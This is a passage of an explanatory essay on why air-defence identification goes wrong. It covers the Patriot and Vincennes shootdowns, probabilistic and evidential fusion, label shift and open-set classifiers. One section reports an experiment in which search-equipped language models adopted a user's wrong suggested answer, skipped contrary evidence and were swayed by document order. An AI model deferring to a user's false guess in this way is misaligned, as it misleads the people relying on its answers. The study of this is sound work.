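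For the Tornado, the broad criteria are the best-supported explanation. Without the missile label, the crew would have had no grounds to fire in self-defence. The public summary doesn't show how tight the criteria needed to be to exclude the Tornado, or which real missiles those tighter criteria would have missed.

The failed IFF was just as necessary to the outcome, because a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. But it explains the outcome less well, because the failure was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore known to be weak evidence of hostility, but both the software and the crew still relied on it.

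The crew shot down the Tornado because they trusted the software, which had mistaken it for a missile. The Ministry of Defence summary notes that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training neglected false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile.

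The crew's trust was understandable. Hawley's 2007 report describes operational tests in which Patriot had misclassified tracks, but training did not include these warnings, and crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's board considered Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Missing data links explain the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and the crew that fired on the Tornado would have benefited from outside information. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre did exchange reports, which made them more confident in a mistake. A link helps only if it provides evidence the receiver doesn't already have. Similar problems recurred after the war in Iraq, on the night in December 2024 when the cruiser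 USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Link 16 data network went down that night, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes several IFF faults aboard the cruiser.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed Patriot's software, but he also told SpaceNews that commanders should have informed crews which aircraft to expect overhead. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, replied that the system had performed as designed. Both could be right, because the system was designed for a different kind of battle.

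There is little public evidence of confirmation bias in the Tornado case. The crew's first information was a missile symbol, and nothing in the British summary suggests they explained away signs of a friendly aircraft. Broad criteria and automation bias fit the facts better. The growing confidence before the F/A-18 shootdown looks more like biased reasoning, although how biased depends on how independent the reports were.

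The RAF board's reviewing officer recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and safe return corridors. Hawley reports that the Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but did not make training much longer.

### Fusing evidence with probabilities

Probabilistic fusion is an alternative to rigid rules. NATO standardised its version, the Identification Data Combining Process, as STANAG 4162. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) explains how the process works and how Airbus, where Bodenmüller was an engineer, extended it.

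The software first attaches a sensor's report to a track. It then looks up how probable that report is for each type of object the sensor can distinguish. For an IFF sensor, these types might be "has a working friendly transponder" and "does not have one". Next, it converts the result into a common set of identities, such as friendly military, enemy military and neutral civilian. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the sources. It multiplies their figures for each identity, applies a prior for the area and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

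Suppose a ship detects an aircraft that gives no valid encrypted reply and is off the published air routes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Friendly military | Hostile | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of no valid reply | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of being off the routes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prior in a quiet period | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| **Result in a quiet period** | **48%** | **14%** | **38%** |
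| Prior when planners expect a raid | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| **Result when planners expect a raid** | **16%** | **65%** | **19%** |

The prior again decides whether the aircraft is probably harmless or probably hostile.

Bodenmüller also describes a check for conflicts between the evidence and the prior. In the quiet period the product favours "hostile" by a wide margin, although the prior makes hostile aircraft very rare, so the software can alert the operator. The alert shows that the answer depends heavily on an assumption, but not whether the evidence or the prior is wrong. A Patriot crew with a similar alert might have learned that their "missile" was a very unusual object for that airspace, though a real missile would have triggered the same alert.

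The software then recommends the label with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the most probable identity. It calculates expected loss from a loss table, which gives a loss for each combination of label and true identity. Suppose the choice is between "assumed friend" and "suspect" for the aircraft in the quiet period, which is about 14% likely to be hostile. If calling a harmless aircraft suspect has a loss of 1 and calling a hostile one an assumed friend has a loss of 5, the expected losses are 0.86 for "suspect" and 0.68 for "assumed friend", so the software recommends "assumed friend". If the loss for missing a hostile aircraft is 10 instead, the expected loss for "assumed friend" rises to 1.37 and the software recommends "suspect".

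Bodenmüller's process switches loss tables when the alert state changes from peace to tension or when an aircraft enters a self-defence zone. An aircraft can therefore become "suspect" even though the probability that it is hostile has not changed. This is a reasonable precaution, but another crew could easily mistake the new label for new evidence.

### Who sets the prior, and when

The prior in NATO's process is called the force mix ratio, and it represents how common each identity is expected to be in the area. Someone has to estimate it from flight schedules, intelligence and past traffic before the sensor reports come in. Researchers have developed ways for operational experts who aren't specialists in probability to enter the process's values and adapt them as a situation changes. This puts the choice closer to the people who know the area, but they still have to notice when the estimate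 needs changing, because an outdated prior misleads both software and crews.

The force mix ratio isn't the only place where an assumption enters the calculation.

| Stored values | What they represent | An example of how they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source probabilities | How often a sensor gives each report for each type of object | Friendly transponders fail more often than they did in tests |
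| Mapping | How likely each identity is to have the property that the sensor detects | An ally starts flying the same aircraft as the enemy |
| Force mix ratio | How common each identity is in the area | Civil flights resume |
| Loss table | How harmful each wrong label would be | Wartime costs stay in use after a ceasefire |

The mapping can include presumptions about nationality. Civilian ships broadcast an identification number that contains a code for the country of registration, and Bodenmüller's software looks up that country's allegiance to help identify the ship. Registration is some evidence of allegiance, but the owners may have chosen the flag for commercial reasons, and a crew can broadcast a false number.

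Patriot's 2003 criteria included no separate figure for how common anti-radiation missiles were in Iraq. Such a figure could have been wrong too, but commanders could at least have compared it with what they knew about the Iraqi arsenal.

### Leaving belief uncommitted

Ordinary probability has no direct way to record that the prior is unknown. A common solution is to give every identity the same probability, but an even split among three identities might reflect either careful measurement or complete ignorance. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the software distinguish these cases, because it can assign some belief to a group of identities without dividing it among them and can leave some belief uncommitted.

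In the earlier example, a friendly aircraft is a tenth as likely as a hostile or civil one to give no valid reply. One way to represent this is to assign 0.9 of the belief to "hostile or civil" and leave 0.1 uncommitted. A civil aircraft is a fifth as likely as a military one to be off the routes, so 0.8 goes to "friendly or hostile" and 0.2 stays uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one report by each part of the other and assigns each product to the identities that both parts allow.

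| No valid reply | Off the routes | What both allow | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile or civil (0.9) | Friendly or hostile (0.8) | Hostile | 0.72 |
| Hostile or civil (0.9) | Uncommitted (0.2) | Hostile or civil | 0.18 |
| Uncommitted (0.1) | Friendly or hostile (0.8) | Friendly or hostile | 0.08 |
| Uncommitted (0.1) | Uncommitted (0.2) | Any identity | 0.02 |

"Hostile" has a belief of 0.72 and a plausibility of 1. Plausibility is the total belief that doesn't rule a classification out. "Civil" and "friendly" both have a belief of 0, and their plausibilities are 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

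The 0.72 comes from evidence against the other two identities. Nobody has seen the aircraft do anything especially hostile, and the calculation leaves out how rare hostile aircraft are. The figure therefore doesn't show that the aircraft is at least 72% likely to be hostile. With the quiet-period prior, the Bayesian answer was 14%, and Dempster's rule gives the same answer here if the software adds that prior as another source.

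Commanders usually need one ranking rather than a range, so Hammond's procedure ends by converting beliefs into probabilities. This conversion, called a pignistic transformation, divides any belief assigned to a group of identities equally among them. In this example, it gives the aircraft an 86% probability of being hostile, so the equal split reintroduces a presumption that the earlier steps avoided.

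Dempster's rule can also hide disagreement between sources. Suppose an observer now reports friendly markings, and the software assigns 0.6 to "friendly" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. About 54% of the combined belief falls on contradictory pairs, such as one source supporting "friendly" and another "hostile". The rule discards that 54% and rescales the rest, giving a belief of 0.63 in "hostile". An operator who sees only the 0.63 won't know how much the sources disagreed.

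Hammond used an evidential network, which connects many such calculations, to rank threats to a warship. He expects it to give more realistic rankings than Bayesian networks because it can represent ignorance, although he concedes the mathematics is much more complex. He worked through three extreme threat cases, which can show that the model behaves sensibly but not how often it would be right about real aircraft. The strongest argument for using the method in air defence is that it can show a crew how little they know, but the crew loses this benefit if the display shows only the final ranking.

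Hammond's network also uses the political climate to estimate an aircraft's intent. If planners have already raised the prior because of political tension, the network counts that tension twice.

### Counting one source twice

A computer can simply multiply likelihoods only when each report brings independent evidence. Suppose two radar stations both start with an 80% prior that an aircraft is hostile, and neither collects any useful data, so each reports 80%. A computer that treats the reports as independent evidence multiplies their odds, 4 × 4, and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A third station that also collects no useful data raises the result to 98%.

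The *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy* contains a formula that removes the repeated prior. In odds, for two possible identities and *M* stations, it is:

combined odds = product of the stations' odds ÷ (prior odds)^(*M* − 1)

For the two stations, this gives odds of 16 ÷ 4 = 4, or 80%, which is the correct answer. The error can also make a crew underestimate a threat. If the prior is 20% and each station has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, each station reports 43%. Multiplying their odds gives 36%, but the correct answer is 69%.

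The formula doesn't help if the evidence has a common source. Suppose Patriot batteries report every real missile and wrongly report 1% of friendly tracks as missiles, so that a report has a likelihood ratio of 100. The Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly sorties to one enemy missile gives a rough prior. One report raises the probability of a missile to only about 2%. If a second battery's report is independent, it raises the probability to 71%. But if half of the false reports at one battery come from interference that also causes a false report at the other, the second report has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and raises the probability to about 5%.

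The crews who shot down the F/A-18 may have made this mistake. If Postol was right about interference, the same interference could have misled both batteries. Even without it, two batteries that apply similar criteria to the same flight path are likely to make the same classification error. Their agreement would be good evidence that something was there, but much weaker evidence that it was a missile. The command centre's designation followed a report from the first battery, so it may have added no new evidence.

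Dempster-Shafer theory has the same problem. If the ship's single failed IFF query reaches the software over two links and the software counts it twice, the belief in "hostile or civil" rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), a since-replaced edition of STANAG 4162, has a chapter on fusing data from sources that depend on one another. Bodenmüller recommends that units exchange likelihoods rather than finished labels, because a unit that receives only "hostile" over a data link can't tell what evidence produced it or which prior and loss table the sender used. Exchanging likelihoods keeps the sender's prior out of the receiver's calculation. The receiver still needs to know which sensor made each observation and when, or it may count the same failed IFF query again when another ship passes it on.

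## What trained classifiers and language models assume

The identification software described so far uses rules and probabilities that people wrote down, whereas a trained classifier learns its equivalents from examples. Engineers collect radar images or signals, label each one, and run a training program that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The model acquires a prior without anyone entering one, because its probabilities depend on how many examples of each type the engineers included.

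### The mix in the training set

Suppose half the aircraft in a training set are hostile. An output of "90% hostile" means that 90% of aircraft that look like this one would be hostile if half of all aircraft were. Over a sea where only 2% of aircraft are hostile, the same appearance should lead to a much lower probability. Researchers call it label shift when the proportions change but each type of aircraft still looks the way it did in training.

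Better training doesn't solve the problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, with perfectly calibrated probabilities on its training mix, needs a correction when the mix changes. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. For each identity, one calculates:

classifier's probability × (real share ÷ training share)

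and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here is an invented example, using the quiet-period mix from the fusion example.

| | Friendly military | Hostile | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Share of the training set | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Real share in a quiet period | 70% | 2% | 28% |
| Real share ÷ training share | 1.75 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Output × ratio | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
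| **Corrected probability** | **70%** | **11%** | **19%** |

Engineers can have good reason to include a higher proportion of hostile aircraft in the training data than occurs in real traffic. A training set of 1,000 aircraft with the true mix would contain only 20 hostile ones, which may be too few to learn from. The extra examples do no harm as long as someone corrects for them afterwards. By contrast, a classifier trained on peacetime traffic would badly underestimate the threat during a raid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a medical example of this problem, in which a classifier is trained before a disease outbreak and used during it.

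The correction can turn a small mistake into a large one. Suppose a classifier trained on an even split of hostile and friendly aircraft says 99% when the evidence justifies 90%. Correcting for a 2% share of hostile aircraft turns the 99% into 67%, but would have turned 90% into 16%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds, but the same error may matter much more at the new probability. Classifiers are often overconfident, so *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating them before the correction.

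Someone also has to know the real mix of hostile and other aircraft. Software can estimate it from the classifier's outputs, but not by simply counting labels. Suppose tests have shown that a classifier labels 90% of hostile aircraft and 5% of other aircraft as hostile, and it now labels 67 of 1,000 aircraft, or 6.7%, as hostile. The true share that fits these figures is 2%, because 20 hostile aircraft would produce 18 correct labels and the other 980 would produce 49 false ones. If the software used the raw 6.7% as its new prior, it would be counting false alarms as hostile aircraft. Even the correct estimate needs data from many aircraft, so it would probably lag behind a sudden raid.

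### When the objects look different

The formula fails if the objects look different from the training examples. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists this separately from a change in proportions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives an example using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces pictures of the ground. On MSTAR, a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, Shaya's network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground with no vehicle in it, and retrained the network. It was still right about the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

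A newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle had the same flaw. With the vehicle removed from the images, the network's accuracy was still 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, accuracy on whole images was only 22.8%. Removing the vehicle's surroundings raised it to 30.8%, so the surroundings had been causing errors.

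The network had in effect learned which vehicles go with which ground. An officer who suspects an aircraft because of the airfield it came from makes a similar presumption, but can say so. The network's high score on familiar ground did not reveal its reliance on the background. Correcting the class proportions wouldn't fix this. These tests used ground vehicles, and aircraft have no ground around them in a radar return, but a classifier could similarly learn irrelevant features of a particular radar or recording site.

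### Types missing from the list

A closed-set classifier can output only the types on its list. If the list contains fighters, airliners and helicopters, it will label a new kind of drone as one of the three. It may do so with high confidence, because a common final step, called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the listed types.

Suppose a classifier's scores for an object are 2 for a fighter, 0 for an airliner and −1 for a helicopter. Softmax gives the fighter 84%. If another object resembles nothing on the list and the scores are −8, −10 and −11, the fighter still gets 84%, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* gives this as the reason that rejecting low-confidence answers often fails to catch unknown objects. The label-shift formula doesn't fix this, since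 it only reweights identities already on the list.

Open-set recognition adds "none of these" to a classifier's possible answers. One well-known method, OpenMax, measures an object's distance from typical examples of each known type and moves some of the probability to "unknown". Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, developed a version for drone radio signals. Their data covered 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background noise, and they trained the model on 20 of these 25 classes and withheld the other five. The model correctly classified 95.12% of the examples from known classes and recognised 96.08% of those from withheld classes as unknown.

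Those are good results under easy conditions. Without a step that removes noise from the signals, the model recognised only 65% of the unknown examples. The researchers used recordings of drones hovering indoors five metres from the receiver, or flying close by outdoors, because many of the more distant signals were too weak to use. An air defence unit would want to identify a drone well before it came that close.

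The results also depend on how common unknown types are. Suppose the model catches 96% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of known types. If only 1% of drones in the area are of an unknown type, about five in six "unknown" alerts will be for drones of a known type. Stricter methods make this worse. Another method that Gao and colleagues tested caught almost every unknown drone but correctly named only 90.86% of the known ones.

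Some radar work is closer to air defence. It uses high-resolution range profiles, which show how strongly each part of a target reflects along the radar's line of sight and which a radar can produce faster than an image. *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP* (2026) reports that its method detects unknown types better than existing methods when the classifier has only five or ten examples of each known type. It scored about 13 points higher on AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unknown target as less familiar than a random known one. But *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes that tests of this kind tend to use relatively clean signals, and an enemy would try to jam the radar.

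Chance can also affect whether a model treats an object as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained fifty copies of a radar image classifier and examined four of them closely. One copy flagged 48% of 1,345 images as unlike its training data, and another flagged 92% of them, even though the copies were, on average, very good at classifying those images. A crew that relied on such a flag would get quite different warnings from two versions of the same product.

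Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicle types can make a classifier worse at recognizing the other types from that angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types taken from one angle and tested them at an angle 45 degrees steeper. Accuracy was 22.4%. He then included images from the steeper angle for 30 of the types, keeping the total number of images per type the same. Accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0%, and the networks labeled 89.5% of those images as one of the 30 types. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to associate the steeper view with the types they had seen from it.

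The networks had seen the ten missing types from the first angle, so this experiment doesn't fully test how they handle unknown objects. Shaya describes the errors as confident, but the experiment counted which label the network chose and didn't measure confidence. The result should still worry anyone who builds a library of aircraft signatures. Air forces can usually collect far more examples of their own aircraft than of an enemy's, and the networks did well on the types they had full data for, so a user would see few signs of trouble. Because the system knows the angle of each image, Shaya proposes that it pass the image to an analyst when a candidate type has no example from a similar angle.

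### Presumptions copied from people

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. In military data, however, an analyst may have labeled an aircraft from the same ambiguous evidence that the crew had, and nobody may ever have found out whether the analyst was right.

Suppose analysts review 1,000 past tracks that strayed from the air routes. Only 100 were hostile, but the analysts expected attacks and labelled 300 as hostile. A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will assign such tracks a 30% chance of being hostile, when the true figure is 10%. It will also get an excellent score if engineers test it on labels from the same analysts. To find the error, the engineers would need tracks identified independently, for instance from flight records.

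Training data can also conflate what an object is with whose it is. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), a commentary in Small Wars Journal, gives the hypothetical example of a coalition partner's Soviet-designed T-72 tank. The software's training data included T-72s only as enemy vehicles, so it labels this one hostile with 89% confidence. The example isn't evidence that any fielded system does this, but the mechanism is plausible. It is also harder to spot than in a fusion system, where an engineer can look up the stored assumption that links a type of vehicle to an allegiance.

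Some software copies expert judgement deliberately. In policy capturing, researchers show experts many cases with different combinations of cues, record their ratings and fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings. A simple model of threat ratings might be:

threat = *a* + *b* × speed + *c* × distance from air route + *d* × IFF result

The fitted weights *b*, *c* and *d* describe how the experts judge, which may differ from how hostile aircraft behave. A model fitted to the US Navy officers' ratings, for instance, would copy their habit of treating an airliner's normal cruising speed as a sign of threat. Averaging over many experts removes their individual inconsistencies but leaves any mistake they share.

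The Navy team's algorithm agreed closely with experts, but that therefore does not prove it was accurate. Engineers would have to test its accuracy on cases with known answers. Policy capturing does have an advantage over training a large neural network on the same ratings, because anyone can read the weights and argue about them.

A model trained on experts' threat ratings can also copy their confirmation bias, depending on its inputs. If the experts saw a track already marked "suspect" and the model uses that label as a cue, it will learn to raise the threat rating because of the label, including by any amount the evidence didn't justify. If the experts rated unlabelled tracks, there is no presumed identity to bias the model's ratings, though it may still give too much weight to cues that experts associate with enemies.

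### Giving a language model a hypothesis

A language model generates text based on its prompt, which may include a user's guess at the answer. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models for eight cognitive biases on general judgement tasks. The models behaved as the biases would predict in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) ran a more detailed experiment on ten models that could search for evidence. They generated small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that the models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question asked who had written a certain set of tables. In one condition the user added a wrong name: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The model could then search or open a document up to eight times in total before answering.

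The table shows, in percentage points, how much the wrong suggestion reduced the models' accuracy and how much less often they found and opened at least one document that contradicted the suggestion. It omits one model because too many of that model's responses were missing.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding contrary evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
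| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The same suggestion caused errors at different stages in different models. The two GPT models often failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but did not open it. The next three mostly opened it and still answered wrongly more often. MiniMax appeared to adopt the user's wrong answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened a document contradicting that answer.

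The search tool may account for part of the GPT result. It matched keywords, so a query that contained the suggested name tended to return documents that supported it. The researchers couldn't separate this effect from a preference for supporting evidence in the model itself. A similar problem could arise if an operator asked an assistant to check whether a track was hostile and the assistant searched intelligence reports for "hostile".

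Instructions to look for contrary evidence made some models more accurate and others less accurate. Qwen3-Next's accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary documents than before. MiniMax opened more contrary documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory.

They also tested anchoring, the undue influence of whatever comes first. The first page of search results always contained the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral. Listing the document for the wrong answer first, instead of the one for the right answer, raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it, order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. This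 suggests that order matters mainly when a model has to choose what to read, although the two setups also differed in other ways. Opus 5's results fit this explanation well. When the document for the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 adopted that answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the document for the right answer, and in 43% of the trials where it did not.

A record of earlier work can also keep a model on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave some models a record of ten searches along such a line. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten irrelevant searches and 100% with no history. Seven other models showed the same effect much more weakly. Describing the work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

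No comparable experiment on identifying aircraft has been found. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models on military decisions, but it measures legal risk, moral harm and regional bias, not whether a suggestion misleads the model. Questions about fictional authors also differ from air defence because the evidence is text that doesn't change while the model is reading, and a wrong answer has no serious consequences. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion easily misleads some current models but not others, and much weaker evidence about how any of them would treat a radar track marked "suspect".

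### Whether to call it confirmation bias

A fixed classifier processes each image separately, so calling the last ten aircraft hostile has no effect on how it classifies the eleventh. If its class mix is outdated, it combines a wrong prior with correctly weighted evidence, as the crew who relied on an old briefing did. If a type is missing from its list of classes, it can't identify that type correctly. Bad labels may preserve an analyst's confirmation bias, but the classifier trained on them isn't reinterpreting evidence to fit an earlier belief. Calling these faults confirmation bias would suggest the wrong remedies, since they need a corrected prior, an "unknown" option and better labels, respectively.

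The term "confirmation bias" fits language models better when a hypothesis stays in the prompt while they gather evidence. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines the bias as a systematic tendency to amplify what a user's prompt presupposes, even when it is false, which avoids the question of whether models have beliefs. This definition is easy to test, but it also covers sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy).

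A stricter definition would count a model as showing confirmation bias only if its hypothesis changes the weight it gives to later evidence. Suppose a report is three times as likely if an aircraft is hostile as if it is not. A model that starts at 20% should move to 43%, and one that starts at 80% should move to 92%. If the second model moved to 96%, it would have doubled the weight of the report because the report agreed with its starting point.

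Xiao and Yu graded final answers and didn't measure such shifts. The behaviour they observed resembles confirmation bias, since some models looked for less contrary evidence and others answered wrongly after opening it. But Xiao and Yu accept that their results could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own hypothesis before searching. This suggests deference to the user, but only weakly, because the models' guesses also differed from the user's in content and accuracy.

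An air defence unit would have a practical reason to find out whether a language model is deferring to the operator's guess or relying on its own first conclusion. If the model is deferring, the unit could hide the operator's guess from it. If the model is relying on its first conclusion, hiding the guess won't help, and the unit would need to start a new session with the original evidence and no record of the earlier answer.

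## How a wrong identity stays attached to an aircraft

When a radar detects an aircraft again, the new report updates the track's position, speed and altitude. But in systems where operators assign the identity, it usually stays the same until somebody changes it, so a wrong identity can outlast the evidence that produced it.

A wrong identity may start when an operator matches a signal from one aircraft to the track of another. A data link can then send the label to other units without the evidence behind it, and if they repeat the label, the first crew may take that as confirmation. A system may also change a track's number, so anyone who asks about the old number gets information about a different aircraft. Rechecking the original evidence before firing could catch all these errors, but the crews of the American cruisers USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024 shot down aircraft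 without doing so.

### What the crew of Vincennes expected

The Vincennes case is unusually well documented because the ship recorded its radar and IFF data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used, and US commanders had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. During a battle in the same area in April, Iran had scrambled eleven F-4 fighters from Bandar Abbas. Vincennes's crew therefore had good reason to suspect that an aircraft taking off during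 the fight might be joining it.

Their orders went further and required them to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Fogarty's timetable for that Sunday appears to contain six civil departures from Bandar Abbas (he counts ten, but some entries share a flight number and time). F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, and pairs of fighters had flown nearly two a day in early June. On those figures, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas on an ordinary day was at least as likely to be an airliner as a fighter. The label did not show how likely the aircraft was to be civil, though the battle may have made "assumed enemy" a sensible precaution. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later promised to correct the rule.

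Iran Air Flight 655 was due to leave for Dubai at 09:50 local time but took off at 10:17. The crew of the USS Vincennes checked the timetable and found no match. Cox (2018), who directs the US Navy's history office, attributes this in *The Fog of War* partly to the delay, the dark room and confusion over time zones. A 27-minute delay is poor evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner, especially when Flight 655 was the only civil flight due before 12:40.

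### The seven minutes

The table combines the ship's recordings with Fogarty's reconstruction of what the crew said and did. Bandar Abbas was three and a half hours ahead of GMT.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What happened to the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy"; its number is 4474 |
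| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131, and Vincennes's system adopts that number |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes reports an F-14 to the task force commander, who agrees that it may fire after a warning |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain, William Rogers, decides not to fire yet |
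| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits, and all 290 people aboard die |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. He spent most of that time directing the fight against the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, the dark room from which the crew directed combat.

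### A military code from another aircraft

The Airbus's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use. Aegis queried the aircraft automatically throughout the flight and recorded no other code from it.

The identification supervisor also had a separate IFF readout, which showed only replies from within a range gate he set. He selected the airliner as it left the runway, so the gate covered Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport could have reached the ship.

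The readout then displayed code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode, and American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched a real signal to the wrong track, though nobody established which aircraft had sent the signal. Airbus told the investigators that it had never delivered an airliner with Mode 2 equipment.

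The tactical information coordinator, who kept the rest of the crew up to date on tracks, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply. If the first code had come from this aircraft, the second query should probably have produced it too. This should have made the crew less sure of the label, but they kept it. The result was not conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft had used every mode at one time or another.

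Someone on the ship may have reported an F-14 before the supervisor saw the code. Several people recalled hearing such a report from the ship's signals intelligence room as the aircraft took off, but the man on duty there denied making it. Fogarty thought the report probably did come from that room. If so, the supervisor already had an F-14 in mind when he saw the code, and would have had less reason to wonder where the signal came from.

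### How the label spread

By 06:51 an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large display, and Vincennes had reported an F-14 over two radio networks. The task force commander couldn't check the identification because the tactical data link on his flagship wasn't working. The carrier USS Forrestal answered that it held the track. But its radar aircraft never detected the airliner, so the answer may have meant only that Forrestal could see the track Vincennes was sending.

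The label also affected the warnings. Vincennes made five calls on the military distress frequency and addressed at least three of them to an Iranian "fighter" or "F-14". An airliner's crew was unlikely to be listening on that frequency, and if they had heard those calls, they wouldn't have thought they were the ones being addressed. The task force had warned arriving ships in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency.

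Four more warnings, including one from Sides, went out on the civil distress frequency to an unnamed aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor that frequency. Rogers still took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. When calls were addressed to a "fighter", the crew's presumption that the aircraft was one helped cause the silence, which then seemed to confirm the presumption.

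### The old track number

Vincennes and Sides had each given the same aircraft a number. At 06:48 the system detected the duplication and replaced Vincennes's number, 4474, with Sides's, 4131. This change was not a computer error. About three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

According to Cox, Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the friendly jet, which was coming down towards its carrier.

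Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange, but some of its entries are consistent with it. During the minute beginning at 06:52, an operator on Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the recorded speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, when Flight 655 was flying at about 380. Fogarty concluded that there had been no "track crossover", but he meant that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at the same time, so somebody could still have asked about the old number.

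Analysts could not extract the actions at Rogers's console from the recordings, so we will probably never know what he looked up. Cox's account is therefore plausible but unproven.

### A climb reported as a descent

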